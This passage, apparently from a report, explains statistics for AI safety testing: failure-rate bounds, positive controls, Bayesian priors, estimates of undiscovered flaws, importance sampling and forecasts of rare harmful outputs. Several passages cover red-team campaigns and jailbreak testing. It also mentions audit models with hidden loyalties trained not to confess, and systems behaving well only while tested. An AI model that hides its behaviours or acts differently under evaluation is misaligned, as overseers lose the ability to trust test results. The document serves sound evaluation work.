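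Repeated responses to the same prompt also provide less evidence than the same number of independent responses. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and calculated that the 2,400 responses were worth about 407 independent ones. Grading the same answer repeatedly adds even less, because a grader that misses a harmful answer once will probably miss it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgements of one item by the same model were worth fewer than two independent judgements.

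Published results do not always make clear which unit they use to count failures. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted failures by prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

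Counting prompts as trials is most misleading for adaptive attacks, in which each prompt depends on the answer to the last. An expert who sends a hundred such prompts has run one campaign, a single complete attempt to break the system. Kaur counts that as one trial, and counting each prompt instead would inflate the sample a hundredfold. A second trial must start again with a different person or a new random start, and carry nothing over from the first.

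Samples become very small when they are counted in campaigns. If each of the four outside firms with clean results on GPT-6 Astra ran one campaign, the 95% upper bound on the next similar campaign's chance of success is 53%. Anthropic's 1,000 hours of clean testing on Fable 5 could represent 25 campaigns of 40 hours, with a bound of 11%, or 1,000 campaigns of one hour, with a bound of 0.3%. The one-hour campaigns give a much lower bound but are more likely to miss a difficult flaw, so counting trials is useless without knowing whether each trial could have found the flaw.

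### Positive controls

A positive control is a system known to have the flaw. Testers attack it in the usual way and record how often they succeed. Medicine has a less formal version of this check. When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

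Suppose an adversarial testing campaign breaks 90% of systems that have a serious flaw and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones. A flawed system then passes 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time, so one clean campaign lowers the odds of a serious flaw ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same if flawed systems failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. Skilled attackers can therefore make up for a small number of trials, as long as someone has measured their skill.

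Now suppose the campaign breaks 90% of flawed systems and 90% of acceptable ones. Both kinds survive 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a clean result provides no evidence about which kind was tested, despite the testers' high success rate. If they break 90% of flawed systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns together lower the odds that a system is flawed by a factor of 7.6, less than one clean campaign by the more discriminating team.

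Developers therefore need both success rates. The rate on acceptable systems is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptable. If testers know only that this rate is below some limit, using the limit gives a cautious answer. Testers also need a reasonable number of trials to measure the rate on flawed systems. If they break nine out of ten control systems, the estimated rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. In that case, a clean campaign would lower the odds that the system is flawed by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9.

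Researchers can build AI systems with known flaws to use as controls. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends checking safety methods on "model organisms", simplified AI systems created to have a particular safety problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not admit to when asked. Auditors found the behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and further training the models not to confess made the behaviours even harder to find. A success rate measured on one type of planted flaw may therefore overestimate the chance of finding a flaw that arose in another way.

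Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse. If the control system fails openly and the real system behaves well only while it is being tested, testers will overestimate their chance of catching the real one.

A system can also pass by refusing every request, which would make it useless. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic design, makes this point, and its developers therefore tested legitimate requests as well. The screen refused none of the 288 they tried. They reported this more carefully than most AI developers report a clean result, giving an exact upper bound of 1.03% on the refusal rate and warning that the bound assumed independence.

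### The effect of prior beliefs

The odds before the test can matter as much as the test itself. Given AISI's unbroken record of finding universal jailbreaks, a developer might reasonably start with odds of 19 to 1 that its new system has one. Two clean campaigns by the discriminating team would reduce the chance from 95% to 19%. The same two campaigns would reduce it to about 1% if the developer had started with even odds.

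A full Bayesian analysis replaces the two hypotheses with a prior distribution, which gives a weight to every possible failure rate before the test. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials it gives an upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. It also gives a prediction:

P(next m trials are clean) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

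A system that has passed n trials therefore has about an even chance of passing n more. After its 5,000 clean queries, the hospital would have about a 5% chance of getting through a year of 100,000 queries without a harmful dose. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need 1.9 million clean queries.

The uniform prior implies that the adviser is as likely as not to give a harmful dose more than half the time, even though it looks neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters. In its example, doctors give a new dye for medical scans to 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The rule of three and the uniform prior both put the upper bound on the reaction rate at 1.8%. Another standard "neutral" prior gives about 1.1%. A prior based on the old dye, which caused serious reactions in 0.15% of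 patients, gives 0.11%, so the same data produce bounds that differ by a factor of 16.

An AI developer that believes its model is safe could easily abuse this freedom by choosing a prior that makes a short test look convincing. It is much more defensible to base the prior on the record of earlier systems and to also publish the result under a less favourable prior.

Using the highest plausible rate can also understate a danger. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three to set the highest plausible false-alarm rate gave the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the average rate given the evidence gave 5.3%.

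The average is also the right value for p in the residual risk formula, because expected harm depends on the average failure rate. With the uniform prior, the average after 5,000 clean queries is 1 in 5,002, so the hospital's expected harm is about $1 million a year. Using the upper bound instead would give $3 million. If the adviser prevented $2 million of harm a year from human errors, the hospital would be wrong to reject it because of the upper bound.

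### Testing again after a repair

After a developer fixes a failure found in testing, someone must decide how much clean testing the repaired system needs. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this question after discussions about a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. The operator wanted to show that the software would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. A simulator could produce realistic emergencies, and handling 4,603 of them without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software met this target.

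Littlewood and Wright found that restarting a test after a failure is less cautious than it seems. Under this rule, testers fix the fault and run the same test again, giving no credit for earlier successes. But the rule also gives no weight to an early failure, which suggests that the software is poor. Even if nobody fixed anything, software that took the test often enough would eventually pass by luck.

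Their alternative counts all trials and failures since testing began. Its uniform prior reduces the first requirement from 4,603 to 4,602.

| Failures so far | Total trials for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total trials for a 99% chance that the next 46 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

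The shop could use the middle column if it wanted its assistant to fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the assistant failed in the 1,000th test conversation, the shop would fix the fault and then need 5,635 clean conversations in a row. If the failure came in the 4,602nd conversation, it would need only 2,033, less than half the original test.

Littlewood and Wright prefer the approach in the right-hand column, where a failure always makes the next test longer than the one before. Even if the failure came in the last trial, the software would need another 4,627 clean ones. They also think a prediction is closer to what an operator wants to know. An operator who is 99% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is left with a 1% chance that it is higher, and doesn't know how much higher.

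Both columns assume that the repair left the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair worked, but Littlewood and Wright concede that it is not cautious enough if the repair introduced a worse fault, as retraining a language model might. Even so, the right-hand column always requires at least as much clean testing as a completely new system would need.

The uniform prior may also make these numbers too low. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) recalculates them for an assessor who will state only how much probability lies in each of three broad ranges of failure rate. It uses the least favourable prior that fits those statements. In one version, the number of clean trials needed rises from 4,602 to 46,861, and the total needed after one failure rises from 9,229 to 52,320.

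For some choices of range, a single failure makes the target unreachable. If the highest of the three ranges starts above about 1 in 4,600, no number of later clean trials will let the calculation rule out a failure rate at that boundary. The assessor would then need evidence from outside the test, such as a detailed analysis of the design, to justify a narrower prior.

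## Estimating the flaws that testers have not found

Most serious adversarial testing finds flaws. The developer can repair those, but it then needs to know how many other kinds remain. Biologists have the same problem when they trap insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. They estimate this from the number of species they caught only once or twice, which is the best guide to the number they never caught.

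### Good-Turing and Chao estimates

Suppose a developer runs 400 campaigns against the public agent from the earlier example. Each campaign produces at most one finding, and together they reveal 60 kinds of flaw. Of these, 12 appear once, 8 appear twice and 40 appear more than twice.

The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next campaign will reveal a new kind:

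P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 400 = 3%

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of campaigns. The estimate works because any of the 400 campaigns could equally well have come last. A campaign's finding would have been new in that position only if no other campaign had made it, which is true of 12 of the 400, or 3%. At that rate, the developer should expect to run about 33 more campaigns before it finds another kind.

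A discovery curve plots the number of kinds found against the number of campaigns, and Good-Turing estimates its slope at the end of the test. The Chao estimator gives the height at which the curve should level off:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 60 + 0.9975 × 144 / 16 ≈ 69

S is the number of kinds of flaw found so far, and f₂ is the number seen twice. The formula assumes that the rare kinds are equally hard to find, each turning up λ times on average in 400 campaigns. The numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With 12 kinds seen once and 8 seen twice, λ is 4/3, which implies nine unseen kinds.

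Some flaws are harder to find than others, and the hardest may not affect the counts at all, so the estimate of nine undiscovered kinds is a minimum. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, points out that any estimate of completeness is therefore a maximum. The developer has found at most 87% of the kinds of flaw.

The 3% is also uncertain. A standard approximation for large samples gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 5.6%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of common and rare kinds. With 400 campaigns, that guarantee allows an error of 26 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 29%.

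Both margins assume that the developer chose the number of campaigns in advance. If it recalculates the estimate every evening and stops when the result looks low enough, it will tend to stop after a lucky day. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer recalculates it. The paper tests the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, with failures grouped into 538 categories using a language model. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of meeting a new category was below 10%. When a cheap automated labeller did most of the checking, it needed 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

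### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture needs only two lists of findings. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake: they mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If team A has found half of all the flaws, about half of what an independent team B finds should already be on A's list. The usual formula, with a small correction for chance, is

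total ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number that both found. In each row of this invented example, the model really has 90 kinds of flaw.

| How the teams search | Team A | Team B | Both | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, all flaws equally hard | 45 | 40 | 20 | 65 | 89 |
| With similar habits | 45 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 60 |
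| Independently, but 40 flaws are easy and 50 hard | 41 | 41 | 33 | 49 | 51 |
| In different areas | 45 | 40 | 5 | 80 | 313 |

Teams that think alike find and miss the same flaws. In the second row, the developer would conclude that about five kinds of flaw remained when the true number was 35. The estimate can still be too low when the teams are independent. In the third row, each team has a 90% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding a hard one, and the estimate leaves out nearly all the hard ones.

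The estimate is too high when the teams divide up the work. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar case where one program listed citations made by label and another listed those made by name. Authors tend to use one or the other, so the lists overlapped little and the estimated total was too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If only four in five of a team's reported flaws are real, the estimate will be about 25% too high.

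Software engineers have used capture-recapture for years to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect the same code. An AI developer could do the same with two outside firms, but it would need to choose firms with different backgrounds and let both attack the whole system.

### Software testing as species discovery

Researchers have tested these estimators most thoroughly on fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a trapped animal and each path an input takes through the code as a species. If nothing has crashed, any crash must lie on a path the fuzzer has not explored, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash.

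In one trial on an image library, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs. This gave an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path, and the Chao estimate implied that the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, the chance was below 1 in a million and the share was 98%. Six more days of fuzzing added only about two percentage points.

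The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had found its latest path 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait for the next one was 15 minutes.

Böhme then ran the fuzzer on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours. For four of them, the estimated total came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours, and for the other two it took 48 hours. In one program, an XML library, the fuzzer had found only an estimated 66% of the paths after 100 hours, and by 800 hours the average count had indeed risen from about 7,700 to 10,800.

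But a curve can flatten and then rise again. One run on the image library stayed near 2,000 paths until about the 65th hour, then jumped to 2,500. A single lucky input can give the fuzzer access to code it could not reach before. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research that traces such plateaus to "fuzz blockers", obstacles in the code that stop the fuzzer from reaching more of it.

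These jumps are one sign of what *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls adaptive bias. Many fuzzers learn during a run by keeping the inputs that reached new code and building on them, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. The paper found that estimators designed for a search that does not learn substantially underestimate the risk that remains after an adaptive search. An engineer who trusted such an estimate might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level she thought she had already achieved.

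Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, measured estimation errors on eight programs. They made estimates during the first 24 hours of fuzzing, ran the fuzzer for another 24 hours to see what it found, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

With a fuzzer that did not learn, the Good-Turing estimate was usually too high, because one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In an invented example, the 100th input raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs then gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece seen only once. Three of the 100 inputs did, which gives 3%. On the real programs, this change reduced the median error to about a fifth.

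The results were much worse with a learning fuzzer. An existing estimator called Reset was at least 100 times too low on average for every program, and typically more than 2,000 times too low. The improved version of another estimator was typically about 30 times too high. An estimate that is too high wastes testing time, but one that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

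### Applying the estimates to AI models

Adversarial testing of an AI model resembles the learning fuzzer more than the simple one, since both people and attacking programs build on what worked. These calculations also depend on counting kinds of flaws, which are harder to define for an AI model. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. It is even harder to tell whether two harmful answers from a language model come from the same flaw.

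How items are grouped can determine the result. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short written items by how many words they shared. Under a strict rule, nearly every item formed its own group, and the number of possible groups seemed unlimited. Under a looser rule, the same data gave finite totals, from about 190 groups on one task to 550 on another.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) shows the same problem in attack data. Four language models each made 100 attempts to break into the same test machine, which had three deliberately vulnerable services. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 attempts, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that its next attempt would use a new strategy is at least 96%. But the model had already broken into all three services, so an estimate that counted services instead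 of strategies would have had nothing left to find.

A developer could instead count two findings as one kind if the same fix would stop both. Li and colleagues suggest such a rule, which counts a failure as new only if existing fixes would not prevent it. This ties the count to work the developer has to do, but the developer may have to build a fix to find out which failures it stops. The developer should choose the rule before testing, because it could otherwise merge categories until the curve looked flat.

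The estimates also assume that campaigns are independent, which may not hold if testers talk to each other. Suppose testers had discussed six of the 12 flaws seen once, and for each of those six, one colleague had repeated the finding in a campaign that would otherwise have found nothing. There would be six kinds seen once and 14 seen twice. The chance of a new kind would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and the estimated number of unseen kinds from nine to about one, with no change in the model. A bounty that pays only for the first report of each flaw could raise both estimates, because hunters would have no reason to report duplicates.

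Repairs made during testing distort the estimates too. If the developer fixes each flaw as soon as a tester reports it, and every fix works, nobody can find the same kind twice. All 60 kinds would then count as seen once, Good-Turing would give 15%, and the Chao formula would divide by zero. Retraining may also create flaws that did not exist when the count began. It is better to freeze the model for a round of testing, repair everything at the end, and start a new count on the repaired version.

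### Exhausted flaws or exhausted ideas

Even with a frozen model and a sensible definition, a curve may flatten because the attackers have run out of new attacks to try. In Erdem's experiment, one attacking behaviour appeared in 57% of the attempts by Qwen and 49% of those by GPT-4o-mini, but in none of the 100 attempts by Gemini or the 100 by Claude. A developer that had tested only with Gemini would have put an upper bound of 3% on the frequency of a behaviour that two other attackers used about half the time.

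Gemini used only 48 strategies, but it broke into all three services in 85 attempts, compared with 56 for GPT-4o-mini, so it was not a weak attacker. The models had different limits on how much of the conversation they could see, which may explain why some never showed the behaviour. The cause matters little to a developer reading the curve, because the estimate depends on the attacker and its set-up as well as the target.

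Training an attacker to succeed can make its attacks less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one small language model to attack another in three separate runs, rewarding it only for success. After 24 rounds of attacker training, its first-attempt success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, but its attacks kept only 61% to 63% of their original variety, measured by how much the attacks written for the same request differed.

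A developer using such an attacker could see successes keep rising while the number of new kinds levelled off. The evidence is limited, because Tava used small models, chose when to stop after seeing interim results, and measured the variety of the attacks rather than of the flaws they exposed. Variety also rose at first in two of the three runs, so a short trial might have missed the decline.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring flaws directly. The researchers gave several methods the same budget to attack an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. Human experts found 12 flaws, a set of attack templates found 18 and an existing automated attacker found 23. The researchers' own program, which had to keep its attacks varied, found 47 and was still finding new ones after the others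 had levelled off. The comparison favours their program because they designed and tuned it themselves, but the model clearly had many more flaws than one would have estimated from where the other methods levelled off.

These experiments suggest that when one type of attacker produces a flat curve, those attackers may have run out of ideas. The developer can check by bringing in a different type. In the example with 400 campaigns, the estimates imply that 50 more campaigns of the same sort would reveal one or two new kinds of flaw. If a new team with different skills found ten in its first 50 campaigns, the first team had run out of ideas while many kinds of flaw remained. If the new team found none, the developer could be somewhat more confident that few remain, though both teams might share a blind spot.

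### What a developer can report

No AI developer appears to have published a Good-Turing, Chao or capture-recapture estimate from adversarial testing before a release. In the closest work, Li and colleagues designed their method for testing before release but tried it on public records of ordinary use, not on attacks, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good-Turing for a different problem, estimating how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions that its data barely cover.

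A developer could still publish such an estimate if it limited the claim to attackers like the ones it used. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its estimate for fuzzing in the same way, to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. For the public agent, the developer could defend this statement: "In 400 campaigns against one frozen version, testers with these skills and this access found 60 kinds of flaw, 12 of them once and 8 twice. A further campaign by similar testers would have about a 3% chance of finding a new kind, and at least nine kinds probably remain unfound."

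The developer should publish its grouping rule, its estimates under a stricter and a looser rule, and a separate curve for each type of attacker. It should also say whether testers shared findings and how many new kinds of flaw were found by the last team to join. If it used attackers that learned during the test, their chance of finding something new could rise, so it should present the 3% as a description of the test so far.

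Testers may have found fewer than 87% of the flaws, because that figure is a maximum. A 3% chance of finding a new kind of flaw also differs from a 3% risk of harm, because the estimators give every kind of flaw the same weight. A harmless oddity counts as much as a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Li and colleagues note that if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm from unseen failures.

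## From rare failures in tests to failures in use

A failure too rare to appear in a test can still be common in use, because a deployed model answers far more requests than any tester sends. Suppose a model fails once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day. It will fail once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and two or more failures occur on about 26% of days. A test of 5,000 requests would have a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw.

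The same rate has very different consequences in the three example deployments.

| Deployment | Requests a year | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | $20 |
| Medication adviser | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Public agent, one request per attempt at misuse | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | $10 million |
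| Public agent, 1,000 requests per attempt | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | $10 billion |

The shop would hardly notice. The hospital would see one harmful dose in ten years, a quarter of the rate allowed by its target of 1 in 250,000. For the public agent, the result depends on how often each attacker asks again after a refusal. The last row is pessimistic because it assumes that an attack succeeds with one harmful answer.

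### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. Many safety tests record only one answer per request and cannot detect this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests miss, using 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and five models trained to refuse. Each model answered every request once, always choosing its most likely next word, and then 10,000 times with the usual randomness.

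| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on the first answer but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 answers. A developer who compares the two models by single answers could easily pick the worse one.

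These were small open models that answer without reasoning first, and they had no classifiers, so the percentages do not carry over to a product like GPT-6 Astra. A company that hosts its model can also notice an account that sends one harmful request thousands of times, though nobody can monitor all the users of a model whose weights are public. The second column may also be somewhat too high. A language model judged the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failures even if the model had refused every time. The actual judge must have made fewer errors than that on Olmo's answers, because Olmo's figure is only 17.9%.

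### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and even that many will often miss a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Engineers who study rare events, such as the collapse of a bridge, have long used a cheaper method called importance sampling. They simulate a version of the system in which the event is common, then correct for having made it common. Applied to a language model, the method has four steps:

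1. Make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often.
2. Sample answers from the unsafe version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. For each harmful answer, divide the probability that the real model would write exactly that text by the probability that the unsafe version would. The result is the answer's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of answers sampled, including the harmless ones.

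As a formula, with k sampled answers,

P(harmful answer) ≈ (1/k) × Σ P_real(x) / P_unsafe(x)

where the sum runs over the harmful answers x. Step 3 is possible because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer.

In an invented example, a model can refuse a request or give one of two harmful answers, A and B. The real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The tester samples 100 answers from an unsafe version of the model.

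| Answer | Probability, real model | Probability, unsafe version | Weight | Expected number in 100 | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.3 | 0.000067 | 30 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 20 | 0.008 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Not needed | 50 | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the correct rate of harmful answers. A tester who took 100 answers from the real model would have had a 99% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

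The method can also be badly wrong without warning. Suppose the unsafe version gives answer A half the time but answer B only once in 1,000. A sample of 100 will probably contain about 50 As and no Bs, and the estimate will be 0.00002, five times too low. The tester would see plenty of harmful answers, all with the same weight, and have no reason to suspect a problem. In the one sample in ten that contains a B, the estimate is about eight times too high or more. The average over many samples is still correct, but a developer normally has only one sample.

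Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by altering the models' internal activity so that they refused less often. To keep the unsafe version close to the real one, they could blend the two or let the real model finish an answer that the unsafe one had started. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for accidental failures, such as inventing facts in reply to an innocent question. The reduction in answers needed was largest for the rarest failures.

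However, the researchers could check an estimate only where plain sampling had found at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the study does not confirm figures that small. Using the method also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers do not.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended the method to much rarer events and tested it on them. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the failure, without needing an example of the failure to start. They reward the copy according to a score that rises as it gets closer to the failure, such as the probability it gives to a forbidden word at each step. They also penalize the copy for drifting too far from the original, which discourages it from learning one route to the failure and neglecting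 the others, as the second unsafe version did with answer B.

They tested this on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could work out separately. One group of ten events had probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Once they had trained the copies, they needed about 1,100 samples per event to estimate its probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, whereas plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling.

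The events were much simpler than the failures a developer worries about. Most consisted of a particular word appearing in a text of at most 50 tokens. The models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, both tiny by current standards. When the event required three words together, the largest saving fell to 35-fold if the words had to come in a set order and 11-fold if they could come in any order. For the more common of these events, the method used more computing than plain sampling. Yang and colleagues also warn that a developer cannot tell from the weights in a sample whether the copy has missed a way the failure can happen.

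### Proven bounds for a single request

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed minimum, rather than an estimate, for the probability that a model will answer a fixed request harmfully. Its program searches a tree of possible answers, with a branch for each possible next token, and follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. It adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability of harm also includes any harmful answers the search missed, perhaps many, so it can't be lower than this total.

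The proof assumes that the tester can read the model's probability for each next token, that the answer has a maximum length, and that a rule labels any text as harmful or not. Once the rule labels a text harmful, the label must stay the same whatever the model adds. In most of the published experiments, the rule looked for certain words, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful. The guarantee therefore applies to the label, which may not match real harm.

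To decide on release, developers need an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. That bound still has to come from ordinary sampling, and it holds only at a stated level of confidence. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the proven lower bound for one request to Phi-4 was about 2 in 100 trillion, and the upper bound, at 95% confidence, was 26%. If a million people a day sent that request, the developer would know only that harmful answers would come between once in 120,000 years and 264,000 times a day. For a request to a small Llama model, the bounds were about 4 in 10 million and 5%.

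The upper bounds are so high because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few complete answers, about a dozen for Phi-4. More sampling would lower them, but only at the slow rate given by the rule of three. The lower bound can prove that a model fails a target. If the hospital's limit for some request were 1 in 250,000 and the program found harmful answers with a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, that version would fail regardless of what further testing found.

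### Forecasting the worst request among many

Importance sampling and proven bounds both deal with requests the tester already has. In use, a model will receive many others, some more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst of these requests will be.

They begin by measuring, for every request in a small test, the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they differ, and the way the highest ones are spaced contains information about still higher ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes this spacing. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume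 the pattern called the Gumbel distribution and convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If the assumption is right, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a straight line when ψ is high. The researchers fit that line, with slope a and intercept b, to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score Q that only one request in n will exceed, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n:

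log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b) / a

Converting back gives the forecast for the most dangerous of n requests, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10^−3) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, ignoring the minus sign. On a straight line of this kind, it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in requests.

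| Number of requests | Chance of harm from the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the versions of those models before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted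 a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these misses mattered little, because the probabilities were tiny. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence, which is far lower than the chance that it would give the same information in some form.

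They also ran a smaller and more realistic trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling hundreds of answers per request and checking each for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no request in the test had more than a 50% chance of a harmful answer, but one in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in three out of four such cases and would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on it in the rest.

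The most dangerous request matters a great deal for the public agent, where one person can find it and use it repeatedly. The hospital is more concerned with the total risk over all its nurses' queries. Jones and colleagues forecast a version of this too, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n requests once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure in use can approach certainty even when the chance of failure on each request is small. The paper's forecasts of this overall chance from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average, which is too inaccurate for a hospital that needs to distinguish a chance of 1 in 250,000 from 1 in 25,000.

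None of the forecasts went beyond about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use would extend the line a thousand times further than anyone has checked. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual test requests can change its slope.

### Whether future requests resemble tested ones

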